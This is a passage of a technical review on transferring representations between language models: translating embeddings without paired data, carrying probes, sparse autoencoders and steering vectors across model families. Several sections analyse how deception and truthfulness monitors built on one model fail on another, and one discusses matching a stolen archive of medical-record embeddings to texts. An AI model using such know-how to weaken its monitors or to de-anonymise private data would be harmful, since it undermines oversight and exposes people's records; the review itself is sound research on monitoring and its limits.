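Cosine similarity is misleading here. From gtr to e5, translated medical records had an average cosine of 0.82 with the correct vectors, but only 1% were closest to the correct one. Medical records resemble one another, so e5 presumably places them close together, and a translation can land near them all without being closest to the right one. The translations still kept some information about the individual record, since in most cases the correct record's average rank was within the first 400 of 8,192, far better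 than guessing.

This failure may have occurred because the translator does not extend beyond the kind of text it was trained on, or because the two models represent medical records less similarly than they represent that text. A map fitted on both models' embeddings of the same medical records could help distinguish between these explanations, but Jha and colleagues did not compare vec2vec with any map fitted on paired embeddings.

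In these experiments, both training sets also came from the same collection. Someone holding a stolen medical archive would have only medical vectors from the unknown model and would have to find similar texts to embed with the known one. Training on the archive might improve the translation, but a mismatch between the two collections could make it worse. The tests on medical records don't cover this situation, because the translators were trained on a million Wikipedia vectors from each model.

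Translation can work between models of very different size. Vec2vec matched 88% to 92% of texts among 1,024 candidates when translating between gte, which has 109 million parameters, and a Qwen model with 4 billion. This took twenty days of training on one graphics card. Vec2vec was much less reliable with CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 35% for translations into CLIP's space and from 0% to 72% for those out of it. These weaker results do not count against the strong hypothesis, because CLIP falls outside its scope.

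### Data, failed runs and hidden pairs

Vec2vec needs a lot of vectors, though not always a million from each model. Jha and colleagues kept a million gtr vectors and reduced the number of gte vectors. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 with either a million or 500,000 gte vectors, 0.85 with 100,000, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. A small archive may therefore be hard to translate by this method.

Training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators, each from a different random start, for a pair of embedding models with the same backbone, and another 15 for a pair with different backbones. Fourteen of the same-backbone runs reached an accuracy of 0.80, but only three of the different-backbone runs did so within the allotted time. Their main results come from the best of several runs.

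This makes it difficult to tell which parts of vec2vec are essential. When Jha and colleagues removed the pairwise-similarity loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space, accuracy fell to zero. But they count 25 fully trained models, just enough for one per reported result. If four runs in five fail anyway, one failed run without a component is weak evidence that the component is needed. The pairwise loss probably does matter, though, because the other losses allow swaps.

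Choosing the best run could reintroduce paired data, because measuring top-1 accuracy requires knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Jha and colleagues do not say what criterion they used. Tuning the settings raises the same concern, since the untuned version also had an accuracy of zero. In principle, one could choose without pairs by keeping the run with the lowest cycle-consistency and pairwise-similarity losses, which can be computed from unpaired vectors. The published results do not show whether these losses reliably identify the good runs.

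Very few known pairs would be enough to choose between runs. Suppose a successful run matches 80% of texts and a failed one matches almost none. With three known pairs, the successful run would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of getting at least one right, while the failed run, choosing from thousands of candidates, would almost certainly get none. Selecting runs by accuracy would therefore not undermine the claim that the two spaces have similar shapes. But someone with no pairs might train several translators and be unable to tell which one works.

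### A linear map without pairs

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found the same kind of translation with a much simpler method, which uses no discriminators and learns a single matrix. It starts by subtracting each model's average vector and scaling all vectors to length 1. The remaining steps are:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres.
2. Find the matching of A's clusters to B's under which the two tables of cosines agree best. If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the tables, this is the reordering π that maximises Σ Sᴬᵢⱼ Sᴮ_π(i)π(j), summed over all pairs of clusters.
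3. Describe every vector by its cosines with the matched cluster centres, as in relative representations, and repeat the first two steps 30 times to get a longer and more reliable description.
4. Pair each vector from A with the average of the 50 vectors from B that have the most similar descriptions, and fit a rotation to these makeshift pairs.
5. Translate A's vectors with the rotation, pair them with their nearest neighbours in B, fit a new rotation, and average it with the old one. Repeat this up to 100 times.

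A final adjustment repeats the fit with 500 cluster centres. Averaging rotations does not give an exact rotation, so the final map may shrink some directions.

The second step matches 20 clusters in the same way that the triangle example matched three: recipes, football reports and contracts. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 clusters, too many to try, so Dar runs an approximate search 30 times and keeps the matching with the highest score. The score depends only on the two tables, so choosing a matching requires no paired data.

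Dar used 60,000 texts from Natural Questions, kept 8,192 for testing, and divided the rest between the two models without overlap. The method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all pairs of the five models. Accuracy from e5 to gtr was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results.

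Dar copied vec2vec's scores from the original publication instead of running both methods on the same test texts. Dar also didn't test on tweets or medical records, so it is unclear whether a linear map generalises better there. For gtr and gte, 20 clusters often led to a worse solution, so Dar used 30. Someone without pairs might not have known to make that change, though even the worse solutions matched about 90% of texts.

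Mini-vec2vec is good evidence for a strong form of the linear view. For these models, a map close to a rotation is enough to match texts, and Mini-vec2vec finds it without paired examples. The result also supports the strong hypothesis better than vec2vec does, because a restricted map is less able to align two unrelated shapes. The evidence covers only one collection of texts and five English-capable text models with 110 to 280 million parameters, released between 2021 and 2024.

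The result is also evidence against the most sceptical reading, that models place the same items close together but share no larger structure. The clusters cover broad themes, and the method matches them by how similar each theme is to all the others. This step should fail if models arranged distant subjects differently.

But a near-perfect matching score does not mean that the two spaces are nearly the same. After translation between different backbones, the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.60. Dar notes that this understates the agreement between the original vectors, because the method removes a large average that all vectors from one model share. Translation still leaves a large error, and matching works because 8,192 random texts are mostly very different from one another.

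This helps explain why translation can look almost perfect here while fitted maps did so badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Suppose the task is to find the same text among random ones, and the correct text leads its closest rival by 0.3 in cosine similarity. When the task is instead to answer a question from a million passages, suppose a relevant passage leads an irrelevant one by only 0.02. A translation error that changes the cosines by 0.05 would leave the first result intact but could easily reverse the second. Matching scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a translated query would search a real archive. The fall on medical records also supports this, because similar records leave little room for error.

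### Growing a few pairs into many

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies two databases that contain some of the same texts, embedded by different models. The task is to match the vectors that belong to the same text, starting from 15 to 30 known pairs rather than thousands or none. Unlike vec2vec, the paper's method cannot work if the databases have no texts in common.

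Their method relies on short distances. They sampled pairs of texts, sorted the pairs by distance in one model, and measured how strongly the distances in the two models correlated within each range. The correlation was close to zero for distant pairs but above 0.8 for the closest pairs in some collections.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified account of contrastive training, in which altered versions of the same text should receive similar vectors while the vectors as a whole stay spread out. Near a given text, a matrix G describes how much the model stretches each direction, so that a small change v in the text moves the embedding by a squared distance of vᵀGv. Keeping altered versions together favours a small G, and spreading the vectors out favours a large one. The simplified loss is

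c·tr(G) − (λ/2) log det G,

where tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal entries, c measures how much the altered versions vary, and λ sets the importance of spreading out. Setting the derivative to zero gives cI = (λ/2)G⁻¹, and so G = (λ/2c)I. The model stretches every direction equally. For two models with values λ₁ and λ₂, short distances then differ only by the factor √(λ₁/λ₂). If λ₁ is four times λ₂, all short distances are twice as large in the first model. The argument does not extend to long distances.

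The weak point is the assumption that altered versions vary equally in all directions. If they vary according to a covariance matrix Σ, the same calculation gives G = (λ/2)Σ⁻¹, and short distances in two models match only if the models' training examples varied in similar ways. That may hold for many commercial embedding models, but it depends on their developers' choices. Chen and colleagues found a much weaker correlation for models without contrastive training, which fits this explanation.

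The method describes each vector by its distances to a set of known pairs, called anchors, and gives less weight to distant anchors. It repeats this with many small sets of anchors, each time linking vectors that are each other's best match. Links found with many of the sets become new anchors for the next round. In a test with 500 sets, the median correct link was found with 48 of them, while most incorrect links were found with very few.

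In five tests with 15 known pairs and 30% of the texts in common, the method found 80% to 96% of the shared texts, and 77% to 83% of its proposed links were correct. The models included recent ones from OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, so the agreement is not limited to the small models that Jha and colleagues mostly used. On a collection of 5.4 million texts, the method found 69% of the shared texts using 30 known pairs, and 94% of its proposed links were correct. This took 55 minutes on one graphics card.

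The known pairs do not have to come from either database. When the method started from 30 texts in a different public collection, 77% to 87% of the links were correct. So someone who can run both models can make the pairs without knowing any text in either database. But the method must grow new anchors, because it found about 2% of the shared texts when it used only the original 15.

In the same five tests, a rotation fitted on the 15 pairs found at most 12% of the shared texts. This is weak evidence about whether a rotation relates the two spaces, because 15 pairs can determine the rotation in at most 15 directions, out of hundreds or thousands. The comparison also left out vec2vec and mini-vec2vec, which learn from the unpaired vectors as well.

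The success of Vector Linking supports the view that models share mainly local structure. It supports a stronger version of that view than Gröger and colleagues propose, because the method also relies on short distances agreeing across models, up to a scale factor.

The near-zero correlation at long distances is compatible with mini-vec2vec, which depends on the similarities between broad themes. Within a narrow range of long distances, the correlation measures whether models agree that one pair of unrelated texts is slightly farther apart than another. Models can disagree about that and still agree that recipes are farther from contracts than from football reports. Averaging thousands of texts into a few cluster centres also removes much of the disagreement about individual texts. A map built on the arrangement of these centres can find the right region, and agreement about short distances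 can help identify the right text within it.

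## Whether a probe works on another model

Transferring a probe to another model tests more of the two models' shared structure than matching near-duplicates does, because the probe also has to classify texts that have only the concept in common.

Sadeghi and Becker provide the fullest test, because they transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and compared each with one built for the target model. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, and transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of its own vector.

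### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

The best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering because texts with the same label vary. Suppose positive reviews average 2 units higher than negative ones on the x-axis and 1 unit higher on the y-axis. Among reviews with the same label, the standard deviation is 4 along x and 0.5 along y.

The difference of averages is (2, 1). Used as a probe, it picks up a lot of irrelevant variation along x, and its AUROC is only about 0.67 if the scores follow bell curves. A probe that relies almost entirely on y reaches about 0.93. But adding that probe's direction to an activation barely changes x, whereas adding (2, 1) moves the average negative review to the positive average.

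The best probe in this example is the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of averages and Σ is the within-class covariance, which describes how much texts with the same label vary in each direction. Here it gives (2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4). In a real model, Σ has thousands of rows and columns but comes from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used

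w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

scaled to length 1. A small λ corrects strongly for the variation within each class, and a very large λ gives back the plain difference of averages. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested probing and steering along the whole range.

For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of true and false answers. The probe had to tell true answers from false ones. Steering counted as effective if it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the Yelp reviews.

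In all three models, probing worked best with λ at or near τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to the plain difference. With the same side effects, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the plain difference. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 cases.

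For sentiment, when the probe and the plain difference both used the steering prompt, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the plain difference's effect. The best probe had seemed to steer about as well as the plain difference in an earlier comparison, but that probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Developers who reuse a probe as a steering vector may therefore get a weak one, even before moving it to another model.

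### Carrying probes between model families

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between models using only neutral texts. They then transferred the corrected direction as a probe and the plain difference as a steering vector, using a different transfer rule for each. The table shows how much of the native tool's performance each transferred tool kept.

| Source and target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
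|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had decided to count a tool as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By that rule, however, nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector fell between the two thresholds. Only one case combined a strongly shared probe with a weakly shared steering vector.

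This verdict is about the contrast between the two tools. The result for probes alone is clearer, since all twelve cases passed the 80% threshold. But they involve only three models and two concepts, so they are not twelve independent confirmations. Any peculiarity of Gemma, for example, affects eight of them.

A rotation transferred the probes almost as well as an unrestricted linear map, keeping 80% to 95% in ten cases. It did clearly worse only for sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the linear map. For most of these probes, the two spaces are close enough to a rotation of each other, as the Platonic view predicts. The exceptions support the weaker view that some pairs need a map that can also stretch the space.

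### How much of the probe is lost

Sadeghi and Becker also compared the probes by d-prime (d′), because AUROC changes little near its maximum. D-prime is the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On this scale, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native separation. They still kept more than the steering vectors did in nine of the twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness.

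In the worst case, a truthfulness probe transferred from Llama to Qwen has an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.96 for Qwen's own probe. Under the same bell-curve assumption, their d-primes are about 1.6 and 2.5. If the threshold is set so that 1% of negative examples cause a false alarm, the transferred probe would catch 24% of positive examples and Qwen's own probe would catch 57%. So a transferred probe that keeps 81% of the performance of the model's own probe by one measure may catch fewer than half as many positive examples.

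Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral ones. Probes and steering vectors might both transfer better with a map fitted on more varied texts. An imperfect map may also harm steering vectors more than probes, so the results do not establish that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

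Sadeghi and Becker also transferred a probe for something closer to a model's own state, namely whether it knows the answer to a question. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. The models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, but a probe built from one model's labels kept 89% to 96% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC when it predicted another model's labels.

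A probe could do well here by recognising obscure subjects, which most models know little about, so this result may not contradict the expectation that concepts about a model's own behaviour transfer poorly. In most of the "unknown" cases the model had declined to answer, so the probe mainly separated questions a model would decline from those it would answer correctly. It was much worse at separating hesitant errors from errors the model repeated consistently. Even the native probes reached only 0.59 to 0.71 on that task, while the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, which requires no probe to compute, reached 0.69 to 0.87.

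### Probes and feature dictionaries within one family

Moving a probe between sizes of one model family should be easier, because the models share their tokenizer and training data. In stitching experiments, Chen and colleagues moved probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one. Averaged over eight classification tasks, an ordinary probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

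Chen and colleagues also tested probes that use only 1 to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. Transferred unchanged to the larger model, these probes did much better than chance on most tasks but poorly on those about code and language. When the researchers kept the transferred features but refitted the classifier on the larger model's activations, accuracy rose almost to that of a probe trained on that model. The features evidently still contained the information, but the old classifier weighted them wrongly or set its threshold in the wrong place. Refitting fixes this but requires labelled examples from the new model, which transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

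A whole sparse autoencoder can be transferred in the same way. Its encoder directions follow the rule for probes because they detect features, and its decoder directions follow the rule for steering vectors because they write those features back into the activation. Without further training, the share of variation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce rose from 17% to 52% when it was transferred between the two Pythia models, and from 11% to 39% between two sizes of GPT-2.

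But an autoencoder carried over from another model is a good starting point for training a new one. An autoencoder trained from the carried version needed 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation in the larger Pythia model. Fitting the map took only about 1% as much computation as a full training run.

The saving depends on already having the smaller autoencoder. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and that training the larger one from scratch took 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Halving the larger figure would save 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so training the smaller autoencoder for this purpose alone would take more computation than it saved. These estimates leave out the computation needed to run the models and collect activations. The benefit goes mainly to developers who want autoencoders for several sizes of a model anyway.

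Chen and colleagues also examined which features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, and classed features that were active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. A probe for deception or toxicity depends on semantic features, so a good average over many features is a poor guide to whether that particular probe will transfer.

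### Maps that combine several layers

A probe can also lose accuracy because the map connects the wrong layers. To avoid choosing one layer in advance, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, use all of the new model's layers to reconstruct each layer of the old one. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the new model and collect the last token's activation at every layer.
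2. For each layer of the old model, compute a weighted average of these activations. A small attention network sets the weights separately for each prompt.
3. Pass each average through a matrix and a small neural network, which are the same for all layers, to obtain an activation in the old model's space.
4. Apply the old model's probe to the result.

They trained such maps on about a thousand prompts for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights linked layers at roughly the same relative depth in the two models, but each layer of the old model drew on several neighbouring layers in the new one. Keeping only the most heavily weighted layer made the reconstructed activations noticeably harder to match with the real ones.

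The benefit for probes was smaller. Sudakov and colleagues used a probe that predicts whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct. Its average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69 with the many-to-many maps, depending on which model had more layers, and 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were paired by relative depth. When the new model was the deeper one, the many-to-many map raised the share of activations matched correctly from 76% to 85%, but it raised the probe's AUROC only from 0.654 to 0.658, less than the variation between training runs. This is further evidence that a map can improve substantially overall without transferring a given probe much better.

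An AUROC of 0.69 is too low for a useful monitor, but transferring the probe may not be the cause. Sadeghi and Becker's native probes scored only 0.61 to 0.64 on a related task. That task was to distinguish wrong answers to questions the model sometimes got right from its other wrong answers.

### Shared coordinates for ten concepts

Fitting a separate map for every pair of models takes more work as the number of models grows. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) instead describe all models' activations in one set of coordinates. They ran 300 anchor prompts through each model and represented every other activation by its cosines with the anchors' activations, much as in relative representations. They trained probes for ten concepts on four models and applied them to a fifth, for which they had only the anchors' activations.

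AUROC averaged 0.95 when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi. A classifier choosing which of the ten concepts a prompt belonged to was right 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The examples make some of the tasks too easy, so these results are weaker evidence for a shared space than they seem.

For toxicity, the positive examples were offensive online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a probe could separate them without detecting toxicity. The two classes also came from different collections for mathematics and factual questions. AUROC was 1.00 for toxicity, mathematics and factual questions, but lower for sentiment (0.88) and for anger against joy (0.77), where both classes came from the same collection. Different sources do not fully explain the high scores, however, because probes for sycophancy and for harmful requests reached 1.00 and 0.95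 with examples from a single collection.

The ten-way test has a similar weakness. Gender bias and racial bias were the only two concepts whose examples came from the same collection, and the classifier often confused them. With Mistral as the new model, it recognised 1% of the racial-bias examples. Some of its success on the other concepts may therefore come from recognising the collection rather than the concept.

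Kim and Han also chose a layer in each model based on how closely its concept directions matched those of the other models. Finding these directions takes labelled examples, so this choice seems to use labels from the new model too. If so, the results may overstate how well the method would work on a model for which nobody has labels.

Results were much worse when Gemma was the fifth model, with AUROC falling to 0.61 for sentiment and 0.56 for scientific reasoning. Yet Sadeghi and Becker found that probes carried into a newer version of Gemma kept 86% to 91% of native performance. The coordinates may explain why these results differ. In the newer Gemma, a large part of the difference of averages is unrelated to the concept, and a few strong directions of this kind can dominate a cosine. A fitted linear map can reduce their influence. Gemma's poor result is therefore weak evidence that it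 lacks the concepts the other models share.

### Lost in transfer, or unreliable from the start

A transferred probe may fail because the map between the models lost the concept, or because the probe was already unreliable on its original model, which transfer does not fix. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred the plain difference of averages as a probe, its AUROC on the new model had a correlation of 0.98 with its AUROC on the original. The probe built on Gemma, which had barely worked there, scored 0.52 to 0.58 on the other two models.

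Changing how a probe is used can reduce its accuracy as much as moving it to another model. In the table's twelve cases, transfer reduced AUROC by roughly 0.04 to 0.09. On the original models, using the highest score over all tokens instead of the last token's score reduced AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. This change is realistic because monitoring a chatbot's output as it writes would require applying the probe to many tokens.

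Probes can also do worse when the subject matter changes. Sadeghi and Becker cite earlier evidence that truthfulness probes built on one dataset can do poorly on others. They built their own probes on some questions from a dataset and tested them on other questions from the same dataset, so their results do not show how well the probes would work on other datasets, with either the old model or the new one.

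A further problem with probing for deception is that deception differs from falsehood. A truthfulness probe would wrongly flag a model that repeats a popular misconception without deceiving anyone, and would miss a model that misleads a user with carefully chosen true statements.

Researchers can collect examples of deception by telling a model to lie. A probe built from these examples might respond to the instruction, the falsehood or the tone of the answers. Testing it on lies that differ in style, such as curt and polite ones, and in domain, such as lies about geography and false claims that a program passed its tests, would help to tell these apart. If the probe fails on such lies in its own model, a better map to another model will not fix the problem.

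Separating the two kinds of failure requires testing both the native and the carried probe on familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose the native probe's AUROC falls from 0.96 on familiar texts to 0.70 on unfamiliar ones, and the carried probe's falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Chance is 0.50, so on the unfamiliar texts the carried probe keeps 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%, of the native probe's performance above chance. By that measure the transfer worked, but neither probe would be much use. Most of the problem lies in the examples used to build the probe, so developers should collect more varied ones before they try to improve the map.

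### What a carried monitor would have to show

Before relying on a monitor built for another model, developers should test it on labelled outputs from the new model. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes read answers from a dataset, whereas a monitor would read the model's own outputs. AUROC does not show whether the old threshold still suits the new model, so the test should also report the false-alarm and detection rates at the threshold developers intend to use.

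When a behaviour is rare, a monitor's false-alarm rate matters most. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 24% of the deceptive answers but also flags 1% of the honest ones. In a million answers, it would catch 24 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

Testing a monitor on a new model takes only a few hundred labeled answers. If it raises no false alarms on 300 honest answers, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A hundred deceptive answers are enough to estimate its detection rate to within about ten percentage points. But Kim and Han built each of their concept directions from only 100 positive and 100 negative examples. A developer with enough labels to test a transferred monitor could therefore probably build one directly on the new model too, and the transferred monitor is worth using only if it performs better.

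The test should also cover the styles and subjects the monitor will be used on, and compare the monitor with simpler signals, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word or the output of a second model that reads the text. If a simpler signal works equally well, mapping activations is unnecessary.

A probe carried over from another model can still save work when examples are hard to find. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, finding a hundred deceptive answers by labelling at random would take about a million labels. Developers could instead label the answers that the carried probe scores highest and use them to train a new probe on the target model. They would also need examples from other sources, or the new probe would learn only the kinds of deception that the old one already detects.

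## Whether a steering vector works on another model

Steering vectors are harder to transfer than probes. A probe only reads the target model's activations, but a steering vector changes them, and the target's later layers have to compute with the result. This may be why the steering vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred usually kept less of their original effect than the probes did. Many studies report that transferred vectors work, but it is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from a real match between the two models, because adding almost any large vector changes a model's output in some way.

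### The demonstrations of 2025

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned maps between models' activation spaces and used them to transfer steering vectors for two safety tasks. One task was to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The other involved refusing harmful prompts. In both, the transferred vectors changed the target model's outputs as predicted.

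*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear map between two models works for several different concepts. This matters because a linear map can fit a few steering vectors perfectly even if the two models are unrelated. Showing that the map is more general requires testing it on concepts that weren't used to fit it.

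Huang and colleagues also found that vectors from smaller models could control larger ones. Bello and colleagues tested their linear hypothesis from a smaller model to a larger one too, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. These results are compatible with the stitching experiments, in which the larger Gemma predicted text poorly from the smaller one's activations. Steering requires much less of the map, because the target model keeps its own activations and the map only has to supply one direction to add to them.

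*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted its maps on output token vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token. Every token that two models share gives a pair of vectors to fit on, so neither model has to process any text. However, the map describes the models' outputs, while developers usually steer in the middle layers. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also avoids labelled examples of the concept, by aligning each new model with a reference space whose concepts are already known.

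Steering vectors for some concepts transfer much better than others. Chen and colleagues conclude from their stitching experiments that transferred vectors can work well, but they also found near-total failures when steering a model's output language. For Bulgarian, the smaller Gemma-2's own vector succeeded in 31% of cases, and a vector transferred from the larger model succeeded in 1%. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better, probably because the texts used to fit the map covered those languages better.

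### Comparing with the target's own vector

*Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) tested steering transfer across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), the average win rates were 71.0% for translated vectors, 68.0% for the target model's own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. A "universal" direction scored 67.3%.

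The native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so the test had almost no steering effect to transfer. The translated vectors beat it by 5.3 points, or 230% of the native gain, but this ratio is more likely to reflect the tiny denominator than an improvement through translation. Pinto does not define the baseline. If it is the unsteered model, steering barely worked in these tests. If it is a control such as a random vector, most of the apparent success had nothing to do with the concept.

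Each pair's win rate is also reported at its best steering strength, which favours steered models over any baseline without a strength to choose. Suppose a useless vector has a true win rate of 68%, and researchers try it at five strengths with 250 comparisons each. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of five independent rates will be about 3.5 points too high on average, which is more than most of the differences between Agarwal's figures.

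The translated vectors' advantage was not statistically significant (t = 1.85, p = 0.14), but they may still have had an effect. With only four degrees of freedom, the t-value had to reach 2.78 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could detect only large differences. Agarwal's figures are therefore compatible with anything from a modest benefit to none, and they are not good evidence for or against the optimistic claims of 2025.

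Results also differ widely between pairs of models. Sudakov and colleagues transferred steering vectors for refusal with several kinds of map, applying them at the strength that suited the target model's own vector. The effect ranged from almost none to strong, depending on the pair and the map. For some pairs, it also varied greatly between training runs of the same map. An average over pairs is therefore a poor predictor of whether a vector will work on a particular model.

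### Which strength to compare at

A transferred vector may point in a useful direction but need a different strength. Suppose the effect at strength s is s²/(s² + m²), where m is the strength that produces half the full effect. If m is 5 for the native vector and 10 for the transferred one, their effects at strength 5 are 0.5 and 0.2, so the transferred vector has 40% of the native vector's effect. At strength 20, the effects are 0.94 and 0.80, and the share rises to 85%.

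Pinto found this problem when moving steering vectors from ordinary chat to agent tasks, in which the same model works through several steps and calls tools. In all five experiments that allowed the comparison, steering had less effect in agent tasks than in chat at some strengths and more at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in agent tasks ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat. For Gemma-3-12B, steering reached half its full effect at a 38% lower strength in agent tasks than in chat. If changing the task can make the ratio vary with strength, changing the model probably can too, so a ratio measured at a single strength is hard to interpret.

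Changing a steering vector's strength can also change what it does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He optimised the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary steering vectors may be much more predictable. But his result shows that a direction doesn't always have the same effect at every length, so a map between models that gets a vector's length wrong could change the vector's effect as well as weaken it.

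In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that steering with a direction for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates, worked on an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a sibling model trained to reason at length. The two models share an architecture, so further training alone may be enough to break a steering method. But they took the direction from a linear probe and applied it at one fixed strength. Good probes are often poor steering vectors, so a better direction or a different strength might have worked.

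### Steering larger models that call tools

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred vectors that affect whether a model makes harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by where they live. They moved the vectors from smaller to larger models within the Qwen3.5 (9 to 27 billion parameters), Ministral-3 (8 to 14 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 to 70 billion) families. They counted harmful calls rather than written refusals, because a model can refuse in its text and still make the call.

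The transfer reportedly succeeded, even to the 70-billion-parameter model. Encouragingly, fitting the maps required only harmless requests, not paired harmful examples. But both models in each pair came from the same family, so the result does not extend to transfer between families.

The method also needs a lot of data from the target. To choose the layer, Bonás and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of each target to predict its harmful calls, and checked the probes on 2,560 of the target's responses. They also used the target to choose the strength, with separate scenarios. Estimating a direction took only 700 responses, so developers who followed this procedure would already have enough labelled data to build a native vector, as Bonás and colleagues did for comparison. Transfer would be more useful if the layer and strength could be set without labels from the target, or if the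 target made too few harmful calls to estimate a direction from.

Their map can also turn a minor part of the source vector into a strong push on the target model. It keeps only the 256 directions along which the source model's activations vary most on harmless requests, then rescales the transferred vector to length 1. Suppose the source vector is (0.1, 0.995) and the map keeps only the first axis. The result is (0.1, 0), which rescaling turns into (1, 0). The vector now has full length, although 99% of its original squared length has been lost. Reporting how much of the vector remains before rescaling would reveal this.

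### The Jacobian lens

Steering vectors usually depend on the examples chosen to build them, so a failed transfer may be due to the examples rather than the models. Murphy and Brostow instead compute their vectors from the models themselves, using the Jacobian lens, a technique from Gurnee and co-authors. For each word, the lens finds the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it.

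Apart from a rescaling, a language model scores a token t by the dot product of its last activation with the token's output vector uₜ. If we add a small push δ at an earlier layer, the last activation changes by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to the earlier one. The token's score therefore changes by

uₜ·(Jδ) = (Jᵀuₜ)·δ.

A push of a given length raises the score most when it points along vₜ = Jᵀuₜ, the token's lens vector.

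For example, let J have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let uₜ be (1, 1). The lens vector is then (3, 1). A push of (0.1, 0) changes the last activation by (0.2, 0.1) and the score by 0.3, which equals (3, 1)·(0.1, 0). A push of the same length along (3, 1) would raise the score by about 0.32.

The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over 256 Wikipedia passages. The average includes the effect of each position on later ones. They checked the lens vectors by adding each one to the model it came from. In 18 of 19 models, this made the intended word the most likely prediction for at least 92% of the words tested.

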